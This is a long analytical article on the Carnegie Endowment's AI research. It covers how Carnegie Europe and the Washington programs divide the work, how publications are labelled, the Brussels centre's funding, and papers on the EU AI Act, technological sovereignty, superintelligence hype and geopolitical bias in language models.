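# Carnegie Europe and the Carnegie Endowment's technology and AI research

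## How Carnegie divides its AI research among Brussels, Washington and other centres

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a Washington think tank that studies foreign policy and international security. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910, according to Improve the News Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. Its president is Avril Haines, a former US director of national intelligence. She succeeded Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on 28 September 2026, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had announced in June.

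Carnegie sorts its researchers into centres and programs. A centre is an office with its own director, staff and region. A program is a research team that covers its own subject or region, usually from Washington. On 25 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Senior Leadership* page listed directors for five centres: Carnegie Europe in Brussels, Carnegie India in New Delhi, Carnegie China in Singapore, the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin and the Malcolm H. Kerr Carnegie Middle East Center in Beirut. The page did not list Carnegie California, because Carnegie treats it as a program despite its name.

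Carnegie Europe opened in 2007, and Rosa Balfour directs it. On its website, it presents itself first as a source of analysis on European foreign and security policy. AI comes up there once, under the heading "Europe's Future", next to climate diplomacy. Carnegie Europe is separate from the similarly named Europe Program, a Washington team under Dan Baer that works on European politics and transatlantic relations, although the program's standard description of itself mentions coordination with Brussels.

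Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, as it states beneath articles such as the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie's Must-Read Pieces of 2025* (2025). An opinion about AI regulation in a Carnegie paper is therefore the author's own, and a colleague in another office is free to argue the opposite.

Much of the AI work refers to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is applying in stages. The act grades each use of AI as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk, and places heavier duties on people who develop or use the riskier systems (Pouget and Laux, 2023, *A Letter to the EU's Future AI Office*). It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

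Technological sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to use and control key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) gives an example of what such dependence can lead to. When the paper was published in July 2026, a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer.

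### The Technology Program in Washington

Carnegie's main team on AI is the Technology and International Affairs Program (the Technology Program). Katherine Charlet became its first director in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now co-direct it. Corey Hinderstein, a vice president for studies, oversees it and Carnegie's nuclear policy and climate programs.

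The team works on four subjects: AI, the information environment (how people produce, spread and consume information), cybersecurity and biotechnology. On the program's home page, the Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs*, the AI work has three parts:

- Geopolitics and international security, where the aim is to reduce the dangers of a race toward advanced AI.
- International development and economics, which concerns how low- and middle-income countries can adapt to AI.
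- Governance, which means building institutions for AI at the international, national and subnational levels.

None of these areas is specifically European, though work on the AI Act would fit under governance and a technology dispute between Washington and Brussels would fit under geopolitics. The program looks fairly far ahead for a policy team. The Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence* page separates challenges two to five years away from those five to ten years away.

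The Carnegie Endowment's staff page, *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*, listed nobody from Carnegie Europe on 5 September 2026. The page can include people from other teams, as it does Jane Munga, a fellow in the Africa Program, so this is decent evidence that no Brussels scholar held a post in the program at the time.

However, the staff page is a rough guide even to the program's own membership. Five of the people listed have "former" in their titles. Four people are missing who were listed as Technology Program researchers on the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page by 1 December 2026: Nick Corvino, Lucy Luo, Zilan Qian and Leia Wang. They may have joined during the autumn, or the staff page may have been out of date.

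The larger problem is that a staff list records appointments, and people can work together without holding a joint one. Joint work, meaning a paper, event or podcast with named contributors from both Carnegie Europe and a Washington program, can be found through bylines, event pages and episode notes. The notes to one episode of Carnegie Europe's podcast, Europe Inside Out, list as suggested reading a January 2025 piece on generative AI that Sinan Ülgen wrote for Carnegie Europe, and several pieces on AI exports and Chinese AI by Sam Winter-Levy of the Technology Program. A reading list is weaker evidence than a shared byline, but it shows that the podcast's producers in Brussels were drawing on the Washington team's work.

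The same notes mention an episode of another Carnegie podcast from the same month, in which Winter-Levy and Sophia Besch discussed American AI export policy. Besch belongs to the Europe Program, which is in Washington, so the episode involved two Washington teams but not Brussels.

### How Carnegie files its publications

Carnegie's website labels each publication, but the labels don't necessarily show who worked with whom. Two pages about European AI regulation show how the labels work.

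*Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is by Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe. On Carnegie's main website, the paper has "Carnegie Europe" above the title and a box for the Europe Program in Washington lower down. The Brussels edition of the site keeps the centre's name but has no program box.

The second is the letter to the future AI Office, the EU body that would help put the AI Act into practice. Hadrien Pouget, then an associate fellow at Carnegie, wrote it with Johann Laux, who was at the Oxford Internet Institute. The letter has no centre's name above the title, and its box is for the Technology Program.

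Both pieces deal with the AI Act, so Carnegie probably filed them differently because their authors belong to different teams. The tags on an earlier Brussels commentary, Csernatoni's *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?* (2019), fit this explanation, with Carnegie Europe as the primary centre and "Europe" as the program. So do two publications of the China AI Initiative, which the Technology and Asia programs share. Carnegie filed an article by Matt Sheehan, of the Asia Program, under Asia, and it filed a paper whose first author was Scott Singer, of the Technology Program, under Technology.

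The programs listed on a paper's page therefore don't reliably show who cooperated on it. The Europe Program's box on a Brussels paper doesn't mean that anyone in Washington helped to write it, and the Technology Program may have helped with a paper even if the page doesn't list it. That help might be mentioned only in the acknowledgements, or not publicly at all.

Carnegie also applies the labels inconsistently. The July 2026 paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak is labelled Carnegie Europe on the main website but has no program box. A reader who browsed only by program could miss it, although it covers AI agents and cybersecurity, both interests of the Technology Program.

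Other offices label their work differently. Carnegie India's event page for the *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) lists Carnegie India as the primary centre and "Technology and Society" as the project, with no program. Elsewhere, Carnegie India calls the Technology and Society team a program. For a commentary by Klaus and Baldassare (2025), Carnegie listed Carnegie California as the program and the Endowment itself as the centre.

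### Who studies what

The Brussels centre concentrates on EU policy and defence. Raluca Csernatoni has written much of its AI research. According to her Carnegie Endowment profile, she works on European security and defence with a focus on emerging and disruptive technologies, a policy term for new technologies with large civilian or military effects. She is also a professor at the Brussels School of Governance. In April 2026, her commentary "The Fog of AI War" on the centre's blog, *Strategic Europe*, called on Europe to lead on the responsible use of military AI. In the July paper, on cyber operations, she and Patryk Pawlak argued that EU rules assume human operators and static software, and so fit badly with AI agents that plan and act with little supervision.

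The Technology Program looks mainly at American policy and competition between states. Winter-Levy studies the geopolitics of AI and Anton Leicht its political economy. When Carnegie asked its program directors to choose one piece each from 2025, Bateman picked an article by Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins on the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of advanced chips that the Trump administration was preparing to repeal. Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins set out the options for replacing it and warned about chip smuggling and overstretched US officials. Baer, for the Europe Program, chose a paper on defence industries around the Baltic Sea. Carnegie Europe has no separate entry in the selection because the choices came from program directors.

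The China AI Initiative also works largely from Washington and is separate from Carnegie China, the centre in Singapore. Sheehan and Singer co-direct the initiative, and its staff use Chinese-language sources and fieldwork to study China's AI industry and regulation. Singer also convenes Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts.

In August 2024, Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. In June 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published a paper on frontier AI risks in China (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Baer's membership of the initiative's team gives the Europe Program a formal place in Carnegie's China work, which no one from Carnegie Europe has.

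The Asia Program's technology research extends beyond China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report* (2024), the program had added four technology scholars over five years. Besides Sheehan, they were Kenji Kushida on Japan, Elina Noor on Southeast Asia and Michael R. Nelson on the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Sheehan and scholars at Carnegie India were working on the problem of competing national standards for AI and cross-border data.

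Carnegie California studies public opinion and state government. Its main dated output on AI is the *Carnegie California AI Survey* of state residents (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 9 October 2025). Californians expected AI to have a large effect on their work, their communities and democracy, and many were anxious or unsure about those effects. Ian Klaus, who leads the team, later pointed to gaps between women and men and between regions, and to substantial agreement between Republicans and Democrats. In 2024 the team also ran workshops on AI for officials from California, Colorado, Maryland and Utah.

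Carnegie India's work follows the Indian government's AI diplomacy fairly closely. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, one of a series of international meetings on AI. On 30 April, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) published *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays in which they catalogued what the summit had produced and asked what it meant for a Global South country to host it. The centre had prepared for the summit with a conference in New Delhi in December 2025 on how AI could bring measurable benefits. India's Ministry of External Affairs co-hosted the first conference of that kind, in Bengaluru in October 2024.

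The Africa Program studies what AI can do for African economies and how African governments might regulate it. In 2025 it published Sylvester Quansah's "DeepSeek R1: Implications of a New AI Era for Africa". DeepSeek R1 is a Chinese model that upset common assumptions about how much AI costs to develop. Quansah saw an opportunity for African countries, provided they first built the conditions for an AI industry.

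The Africa Program also works with the Technology Program on AI. During the 2024 UN General Assembly, it held a round table with the Technology Program on African AI governance, with partners that included the World Bank and the governments of South Korea and Rwanda. The Technology Program's staff page lists Munga, which is consistent with this collaboration.

In the same annual report, the Carnegie Endowment devoted a page to AI that named work from Brussels, India, California and the Africa Program but did not mention the centres in Singapore, Berlin or Beirut. Csernatoni's paper was the only Brussels work on the page, which mentions no collaboration between her and the Technology Program. An annual report is a selection for donors and readers, so the omission is weak evidence that they did not collaborate. Still, Carnegie described the African round table as a collaboration and Csernatoni's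 paper as the work of one scholar.

### Carnegie Europe's size and money

Organisations that seek to influence EU policy declare their staff and funding in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts' *Carnegie Europe* (2024) reproduces the centre's registration as of 6 December 2024, with accounts for July 2023 to June 2024. Carnegie Europe declared 19 people, equal to 14.25 full-time posts. This figure covers people who take part in activities aimed at EU institutions, so the centre's full staff may be larger. The EU policy fields it declared as targets include foreign and security policy, the environment and institutional affairs, but not digital policy.

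The largest declared contribution was €302,816 from the Endowment. The second largest was €227,685 from Jörn Rausing, a board member of the packaging group Tetra Laval. Rausing also sits on Carnegie Europe's Advisory Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Our Committees and Councils*. The council's chair, Walter Kielholz, was also a trustee of the Endowment in 2024, so the centre and its parent share some oversight.

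Two more entries are for the European Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments, which finances EU foreign policy projects. One is a "contribution" of €135,987 and the other a "grant" of €135,897. The amounts differ only in the order of two digits, so they are most likely a single payment entered twice and mistyped once, though the registration doesn't confirm this.

If both EU entries are counted, the four major contributions total €802,385, of which the EU supplied about 34 percent and the Endowment 38 percent. If only one is counted, the total falls to roughly €666,000, the EU's share falls to about 20 percent and the Endowment's rises to 45 percent. These are shares of the major contributions only, since the registration gives no figure for the centre's total budget. The figures also predate the financial years that ended in June 2025 and June 2026.

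The accounts do not separate AI from other subjects. The EU pays for some of the centre's technology work through EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy (negotiations between governments over conduct and security in cyberspace). Csernatoni leads the project's team on new technologies. The register gives no project names for the two EU entries, so it is unclear whether either one funded EU Cyber Direct.

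## 2019 to 2024: the first European AI papers and the making of the AI Act

In 2019 Raluca Csernatoni was a visiting researcher at Carnegie Europe and a guest professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. She wrote two pieces on the EU and AI that year, both for other think tanks, and Carnegie listed them on its website as media appearances. The longer one, *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?*, was a November policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels.

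The EU had no AI law at the time. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had appointed a group of 52 experts in 2018, and in April 2019 the group published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Officials hoped that buyers would prefer ethical European products to American or Chinese ones. Csernatoni thought this might work, but not while the EU offered little beyond guidelines. In 2016, private investors put between €12.1 billion and €18.6 billion into AI in North America and between €6.5 billion and €9.7 billion in Asia, but only €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe. She asked for clearer and enforceable rules, more money for research, and public education like Finland's free online AI course. She also wanted the EU to answer critics who said business had too many seats in the expert group.

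Csernatoni (2019) disliked the idea of an AI "arms race". In August, she argued in *Beyond the Hype* that AI has so many uses that it is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. In the November brief, she added that talk of a race is itself harmful, because governments and companies that think they are losing will release unreliable systems too early.

### The 2020 study of Europe and AI

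*Europe and AI* (Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova 2020), published in July, was a much longer assessment. Erik Brattberg directed the Europe Program in Washington, Venesa Rugova was a research assistant there, and Csernatoni was still a visiting researcher in Brussels. The study was therefore joint work between Carnegie Europe and the Europe Program, with no authors from the Technology Program.

A 2018 count found 769 AI start-ups in Europe, or 22 percent of the world total. The United States had 1,393 and China had 383. But few European start-ups in any field grew large. The EU had 33 "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion), compared with 151 in the United States and 83 in China.

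The authors used the same 2016 investment estimates that Csernatoni had used the year before. North America invested between about four and eight times as much as Europe, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI gave the top of the range for Europe and the bottom of the ranges for North America and Asia, which made the gap look as small as possible.

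Europe's researchers had an excellent reputation, but European institutions struggled to keep them. Most German universities couldn't pay what top researchers might earn in the United States or China. Britain, which had nearly a fifth of the EU's AI researchers, was leaving the bloc.

The authors largely blamed a fragmented market. Data still did not move freely across the EU's internal borders, and governments had drawn up their AI strategies without much consultation. Germany planned to spend €500 million a year from 2019 to 2025, and France €1.5 billion in total by 2022. Estonia planned to spend at least €10 million on a strategy that ran only to 2021. The governments did not share a definition of AI, which would make a common law harder to write.

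Most of the eleven recommendations follow from this diagnosis. The paper urged the EU to complete its digital single market, align the national strategies, support research and start-ups, and stay close to Britain. It also called for tighter protection for technologies with military uses and more European thinking about military AI. It recommended that Europe set up a working group on AI with Washington rather than look for a "third way" between the United States and China.

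They doubted that companies would police themselves, given the record on privacy, but preferred self-regulation for low-risk uses because early rules might hold back innovation. The final AI Act was fairly close to this position, with heavy duties for high-risk uses and few for the rest. The study deserves little credit for this, because the Commission had already proposed a risk-based approach in its white paper.

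### Washington's advice to the AI Office

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement on it in December 2023. During these years, Hadrien Pouget of Carnegie's Technology Program in Washington concentrated on how officials would apply the law, while Csernatoni studied the politics around it from Brussels.

Pouget and his Oxford co-author Johann Laux published their letter to the future AI Office in October 2023, during the negotiations over the AI Act. The Act's risk grades rely on people being able to predict and measure the risks, which Pouget and Laux saw as a basic difficulty because nobody yet knew all the ways people would use AI or how it would fail. They gave the office advice in three areas.

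**Standards.** Harmonised standards turn a law's general demands into tests and practices that a company can follow. Industry-led bodies outside the EU institutions write them. For the EU's 2006 law on machinery, these bodies had three years and many older standards to build on, and 485 standards accompanied the law when it took effect. For AI they would have about two years and little experience. They would also face questions that rarely come up with machines, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool. Pouget and Laux advised the office to:

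- press for specific standards on the most important uses of AI;
- warn judges and regulators that a system can meet a standard and still not be trustworthy;
- leave some value judgements to courts or outside auditors;
- explain technical questions in simple language, so that civil society groups could take part.

The Commission can amend parts of the act through delegated acts, which skip the full legislative procedure. Pouget and Laux wanted the office to look for gaps between the AI Act and other laws. They gave the example of an AI system that stops a robot from hurting people, which might escape the high-risk category because the machinery law defined a "safety component" differently. They also told the office to guard its independence. They wrote that industry pressure in the 2018 expert group had led to the removal of the term "red lines", meaning banned uses, from the final document.

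The office should follow court cases involving AI under any law and check whether the standards still meet the courts' demands. In 2020, for instance, a court in The Hague struck down the Dutch law behind SyRI, an opaque algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. The office could also advise courts on which harms a developer should have foreseen. Otherwise, companies might escape liability by showing that they followed the usual practice of the time.

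The warning about time has proved the most accurate. In 2026 the EU amended the act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 so that standards and support can be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Other high-risk deadlines move to 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

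The AI Office has also become stronger than Pouget and Laux expected. They predicted a mainly advisory body with little power to make decisions. The omnibus expanded the office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

The EU followed only part of the letter's advice on amendments. Legislators changed the machinery law together with the AI Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, but they used the full legislative procedure instead of a delegated act. They also eased some duties where a failure would not endanger health or safety, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Pouget and Laux had worried more about dangerous systems escaping the rules. There is no evidence that the letter caused any of these changes, and the amendments are a poor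 test of its advice on courts and industry influence.

### Csernatoni's 2024 paper on the politics of AI

Csernatoni, by then a fellow at Carnegie Europe, outlined her argument in January 2024 in a commentary for EU Cyber Direct. In *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* (Csernatoni, 2024), she wrote that Europe could not rely on its market power alone to spread its rules. The full paper, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in March with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

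In the paper, Csernatoni starts from the stories that politicians and companies tell about AI. Some present it as a source of national power, and others as a disruption that will transform society for better or worse. Both kinds of story make the outcome seem inevitable. Leaders who accept such a story fund projects that fit it and stop considering alternatives, which helps make it come true. She therefore asks who gains from each story. The EU's own story is about technological sovereignty, and she finds little evidence that the EU could achieve this. American companies attracted $47.4 billion in private AI investment in 2022, and Europe had few large technology companies.

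This part of the paper is hard to test. Csernatoni shows that European leaders use the language of power and disruption, but not that this language changed their decisions.

Csernatoni's account of overlapping rules is more concrete. By early 2024 the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and several other bodies had issued AI principles or codes, and 28 governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a treaty. Political scientists call this patchwork a "regime complex". It weakens the "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to set rules for the world because foreign companies want access to its market. It also means the EU has to take part in more negotiations. For example, the United States was leading an attempt to exempt private companies from the Council of Europe treaty, and the Commission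 was preparing to resist. She thought the EU would struggle in such disputes without a common foreign policy on AI.

She called the choice between innovation and regulation misleading. With clear rules, companies know what the law requires and the public has a reason to trust AI, so more people use it. Public support for innovation, such as the Commission's plan to open its supercomputers to start-ups, can in turn produce systems that meet the rules. Her figures suggest that a shortage of capital was a large part of Europe's problem. Between 2015 and 2022 the United States received 40 percent of the world's AI funding from sources such as venture capital and Europe received 12 percent, a gap that looser rules alone would hardly close.

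France disagreed, at least in part, arguing during the negotiations that some clauses would burden European developers such as Mistral AI. Csernatoni reports this objection. Her case is plausible, but she doesn't estimate what compliance would cost or how much trust would add to demand. She returned to the subject in 2025, criticising the EU's turn towards deregulation.

### The warning about superintelligence

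To support her point about hype, Csernatoni cited a September 2023 piece by Matt O'Shaughnessy, a Washington colleague who was then a visiting fellow in the Technology Program. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that claims of imminent superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in virtually all domains) rested on doubtful assumptions. Developers had improved their models by adding data and computing power, but both were getting scarcer and more expensive, so the trend might end. The models also still invented facts. He added that self-driving cars had not paid off despite huge investments, and that the discoveries credited to AI belonged to scientists who had recast their problems in a form that AI could handle.

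He wanted policymakers to ask whether fear of superintelligence was drawing attention away from present harms, whether it was being used to justify costly measures, and whom it shut out of the debate. One of his examples was the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies, which covered only models more powerful than any then available and so did little about products already on sale. Licences for training advanced models, another proposal of the time, would favour large companies over small ones. Once governments treated AI as a matter of national security, they would discuss it in forums closed to civil society groups.

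The opposing case is that even a modest probability of a large loss justifies preparation if the loss would be permanent. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her annual address that September. Laws are also slow. More than six years will have passed between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the first high-risk duties, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

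Several of O'Shaughnessy's premises have become harder to defend. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In October 2026 one of Anthropic's internal models found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, with no human input, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence for superintelligence might one day emerge. These results make superintelligence much harder to dismiss as science fiction, though they don't amount to it.

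In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says that AI companies cannot build superintelligence. The piece is a reply to Anthropic employees who had said that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is more moderate, accepting that extreme risks are possible but putting more urgent harms first.

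O'Shaughnessy's questions about cost and exclusion are still good ones, because they apply however capable AI becomes, but the case for his order of priorities is weaker than it was in 2023. The AI Act also suggests that lawmakers need not choose, since it covers hiring tools and facial recognition and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for risks to society as a whole. Csernatoni was less dismissive of existential risk than her citation implies. She asked for better evidence of it, but also wrote that easing the AI race might be crucial to humanity's long-term safety.

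### The April 2024 event and the search for joint papers

Pouget moderated an online event on 16 April 2024 about how the EU and the United States could align and advance their AI policies, according to Carnegie Europe's *Advancing a Transatlantic AI Agenda* (2024). The speakers were Csernatoni; Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin; and J.P. Singh, a professor at George Mason University in Virginia. The event, which the US Mission to the EU supported, counts as joint work between Carnegie Europe and the Technology Program. The event page has no transcript and records no disagreement.

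In her March paper, Csernatoni warned against building transatlantic cooperation on AI solely around China, because Europeans did not share Washington's sense of urgency. The prospects were worse two years later, when CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) concluded that a grand transatlantic agreement on AI "appears unfeasible now". The EU had stayed out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, although Sweden and Greece had joined.

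No known AI paper from 2019 to 2024 has authors from both Carnegie Europe and the Technology Program. One may exist, since nobody has published a full check of Carnegie's bylines for those years. A January 2021 chapter on a transatlantic technology alliance comes close. Csernatoni wrote it with Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect". Bradford was a nonresident scholar at Carnegie by 2024, but Csernatoni's paper does not connect her with the Technology Program.

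The two teams read each other's work. Csernatoni thanked Pouget and Matt Sheehan of the Asia Program for comments on drafts of her March 2024 paper. Some of her advice resembles the letter Pouget wrote with Laux five months earlier. Like Pouget and Laux, she names time, money and expertise as the barriers that keep civil society out, asks for plain-language explanations of the technical questions, and warns of loopholes that companies could quietly exploit.

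## 2025: deregulation, technological sovereignty and bias in language models

In January 2025 Sinan Ülgen, a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, tested how much language models (the systems behind chatbots) differ in their answers to questions about world politics. People increasingly ask a chatbot about the news and get a single answer, whereas a search engine would give them a list of links to compare.

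### Ülgen's test of five models

For *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) gave ten prompts to two American, one French and two Chinese models. Nine of the prompts were statements, such as "NATO is a threat to Russia", and the models had to say whether they agreed. The tenth asked whether promoting democracy abroad should be a goal of foreign policy. He told the models to take a firm position, because chatbots tend to hedge. Only Qwen received the prompts in two languages, English and Chinese.

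Ülgen did not score the answers. He read them side by side and matched each model to a school of thought in international relations:

| Model | Developer | School of thought |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | Liberal internationalism |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta (US) | Realism, centred on American power |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) | Liberalism and constructivism, with a European slant |
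| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Liberal internationalism in English, closer to Beijing in Chinese |
| Doubao | ByteDance (China) | Chinese nationalism |

On some prompts, Llama answered as if it were the US government. It supported promoting democracy abroad partly because this fitted American values, although the prompt did not mention the United States. Qwen's answers sometimes changed with the language. In English, it called Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement "not entirely valid" and defended each country's right to choose its allies, but in Chinese it described the same concerns as reasonable. Its answers on promoting democracy were much alike in both languages.

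A test of this size can show that such answers occur, but not how often. Ülgen did not report asking any question more than once, and a model's answer can vary by chance or with the wording. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, found that some models changed their stance when a question was rephrased.

The division into schools of thought is also less firm than it looks. Llama, the supposed champion of American power, gave answers that opposed going to war over Taiwan and condemned NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as illegal. Mistral's answer on Taiwan was the most hawkish. With only ten prompts, it is hard to tell a worldview from unconnected answers. Ülgen himself called for deeper studies and more consistency tests.

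A much larger study supports his point about language. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three current models to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, so language changed only how strongly they took that side, a milder effect than Qwen's reversal on NATO.

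Ülgen suspected that Qwen draws on Chinese texts when it answers in Chinese, but there is some evidence against this. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users. They asked the models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in an invented dispute. Before post-training, a small version of Qwen was roughly neutral about China. Afterwards, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 when prompted in English and about 7 to 1 when prompted in Chinese, the opposite of what Ülgen saw.

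Bladon and Bent used small models, left out topics such as Taiwan, and could not rule out that post-training merely exposes an existing bias. Still, their result affects Ülgen's main recommendation, that developers reveal more about their training methods and data. A list of training texts might not cover post-training, the stage that their result suggests matters most.

The developer's nationality is also a poor guide to a model's geopolitical preferences. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data*, had four models vote on 5,555 UN General Assembly resolutions. In votes since 2001, the Chinese model DeepSeek was closer to France than to any other permanent member of the Security Council.

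### The podcast with the Technology Program

Ülgen's study led to a joint podcast episode with Washington, *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Order*, which Carnegie released on 16 April 2025. Rym Momtaz, who edits Carnegie Europe's blog, interviewed Ülgen and Sam Winter-Levy of the Technology Program.

Ülgen spoke first, about bias. He compared the enthusiasm for chatbots with the early days of Twitter, when many people expected social media to be good for democracy. He advised listeners to ask two models the same question and compare the answers. He was less precise about his results than in the paper. He said that both Chinese models changed their answers with the language, though he had tested only Qwen in both languages, and he recalled Llama's "US government" answer as one about NATO.

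He also explained the European side of the dispute over technology rules. EU laws pursue several public goals at once, so they cost companies more to follow than American laws do. The EU also worries about markets dominated by a few firms, most of them American. European governments want sovereignty over AI partly for the revenue and partly because other states could use the technology as a weapon against them.

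Winter-Levy added dangers that Ülgen had not covered, such as AI that helps people design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He said the Trump administration had dropped much of Biden's domestic effort to make companies test their models and disclose more about them, but he saw continuity in policy abroad. The first Trump administration had started the controls on chip exports to China, Biden had widened them, and Winter-Levy expected Trump to continue them. He thought it was too early to say what would happen to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly every country, including those in Europe.

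He used the Gulf to show how chip controls give Washington influence. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have energy, money and few obstacles to building data centres, but they need advanced chips. American companies design nearly all of these and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so the US government can block their export. If it does, the Gulf states may invest in Chinese companies instead, and Europeans who lose access may try to build their own industry.

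The two contributions complemented each other well. Ülgen explained why Europe wants technological sovereignty, and Winter-Levy explained how much of the supply chain is under American control. But Momtaz questioned them mostly in turn, and they did not test each other's claims. Europe Inside Out brought together work the two men had already done separately and produced no new research.

No AI paper from 2025 is known to have authors from both teams, but Ülgen thanked Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and Csernatoni for comments on his study. In her May 2025 paper, Csernatoni thanked nobody from the Technology Program, though she had thanked Pouget in 2024.

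Ülgen may also have a formal tie to the Technology and International Affairs program. His profile on Carnegie's website lists it as one of his affiliations, but the program's staff page did not include him in September 2026. The listing may reflect earlier work, such as his 2016 book on transatlantic leadership in cyberspace.

### Csernatoni's case against deregulation

By the spring of 2025 the EU had begun to loosen its plans for AI. The Commission had dropped a proposed AI liability directive that would have spared people harmed by an AI system from having to prove exactly how it caused the damage. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) argued that this kind of deregulation would weaken protections for Europeans without making their AI companies stronger.

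She begins by arguing that a shortage of money holds those companies back. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Firms such as Mistral therefore struggle to keep up with American rivals, and European companies increasingly turn to foreign investors. She also blames the European market's continuing division along national lines, but does not estimate what this costs.

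The third is dependence on foreign infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2 percent. Csernatoni considers this a security risk as well as an economic one. She cites reports in March 2025 that Washington was willing to use its control over Starlink, a satellite internet service, to pressure Ukraine.

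She then concludes that light regulation does not explain American success. The US government paid for much of the early work behind the internet and GPS, and private investors arrived once the risk had fallen. If that is right, cutting Europe's rules would not reproduce what made Silicon Valley successful.

Without the liability directive, people have less protection against discrimination and purely financial harm. Deregulation would also make the EU less convincing when it asks other countries to adopt its standards, and give large technology companies more influence over the rules that remain.

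Csernatoni made three recommendations:

- The EU should invest much more, and use public money to attract private capital, so that promising start-ups do not leave or sell themselves to foreign buyers.
- It should build the EuroStack, a proposed set of European technologies that runs from chips and data centres to software.
- It should adopt common rules for AI with both civilian and military uses, including shared criteria for classifying systems and matching export controls.

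The second would be extremely expensive. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, had estimated that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years, some of it from private investors. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €50 billion investment initiative for AI, a sixth of that sum. Csernatoni does not say which parts of the EuroStack the EU should build first if it cannot afford them all.

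Her figures are better evidence of the funding gap than of its cause. The rules may be part of why investors hold back, and she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict regulation, deserved or not, deters founders and venture capitalists. The timing supports her argument, however, because the AI Act's obligations were not yet in force when the 2023 gap appeared, though investors could anticipate them. Older laws, above all the EU's data protection regulation, could still explain part of the gap.

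### The case for simpler rules, and what the EU changed

The critics draw many of their arguments from a 2024 report on the EU's economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Csernatoni takes her investment figures from the same report, but Draghi also blamed Europe's poor competitiveness largely on restrictive and inconsistent regulation.

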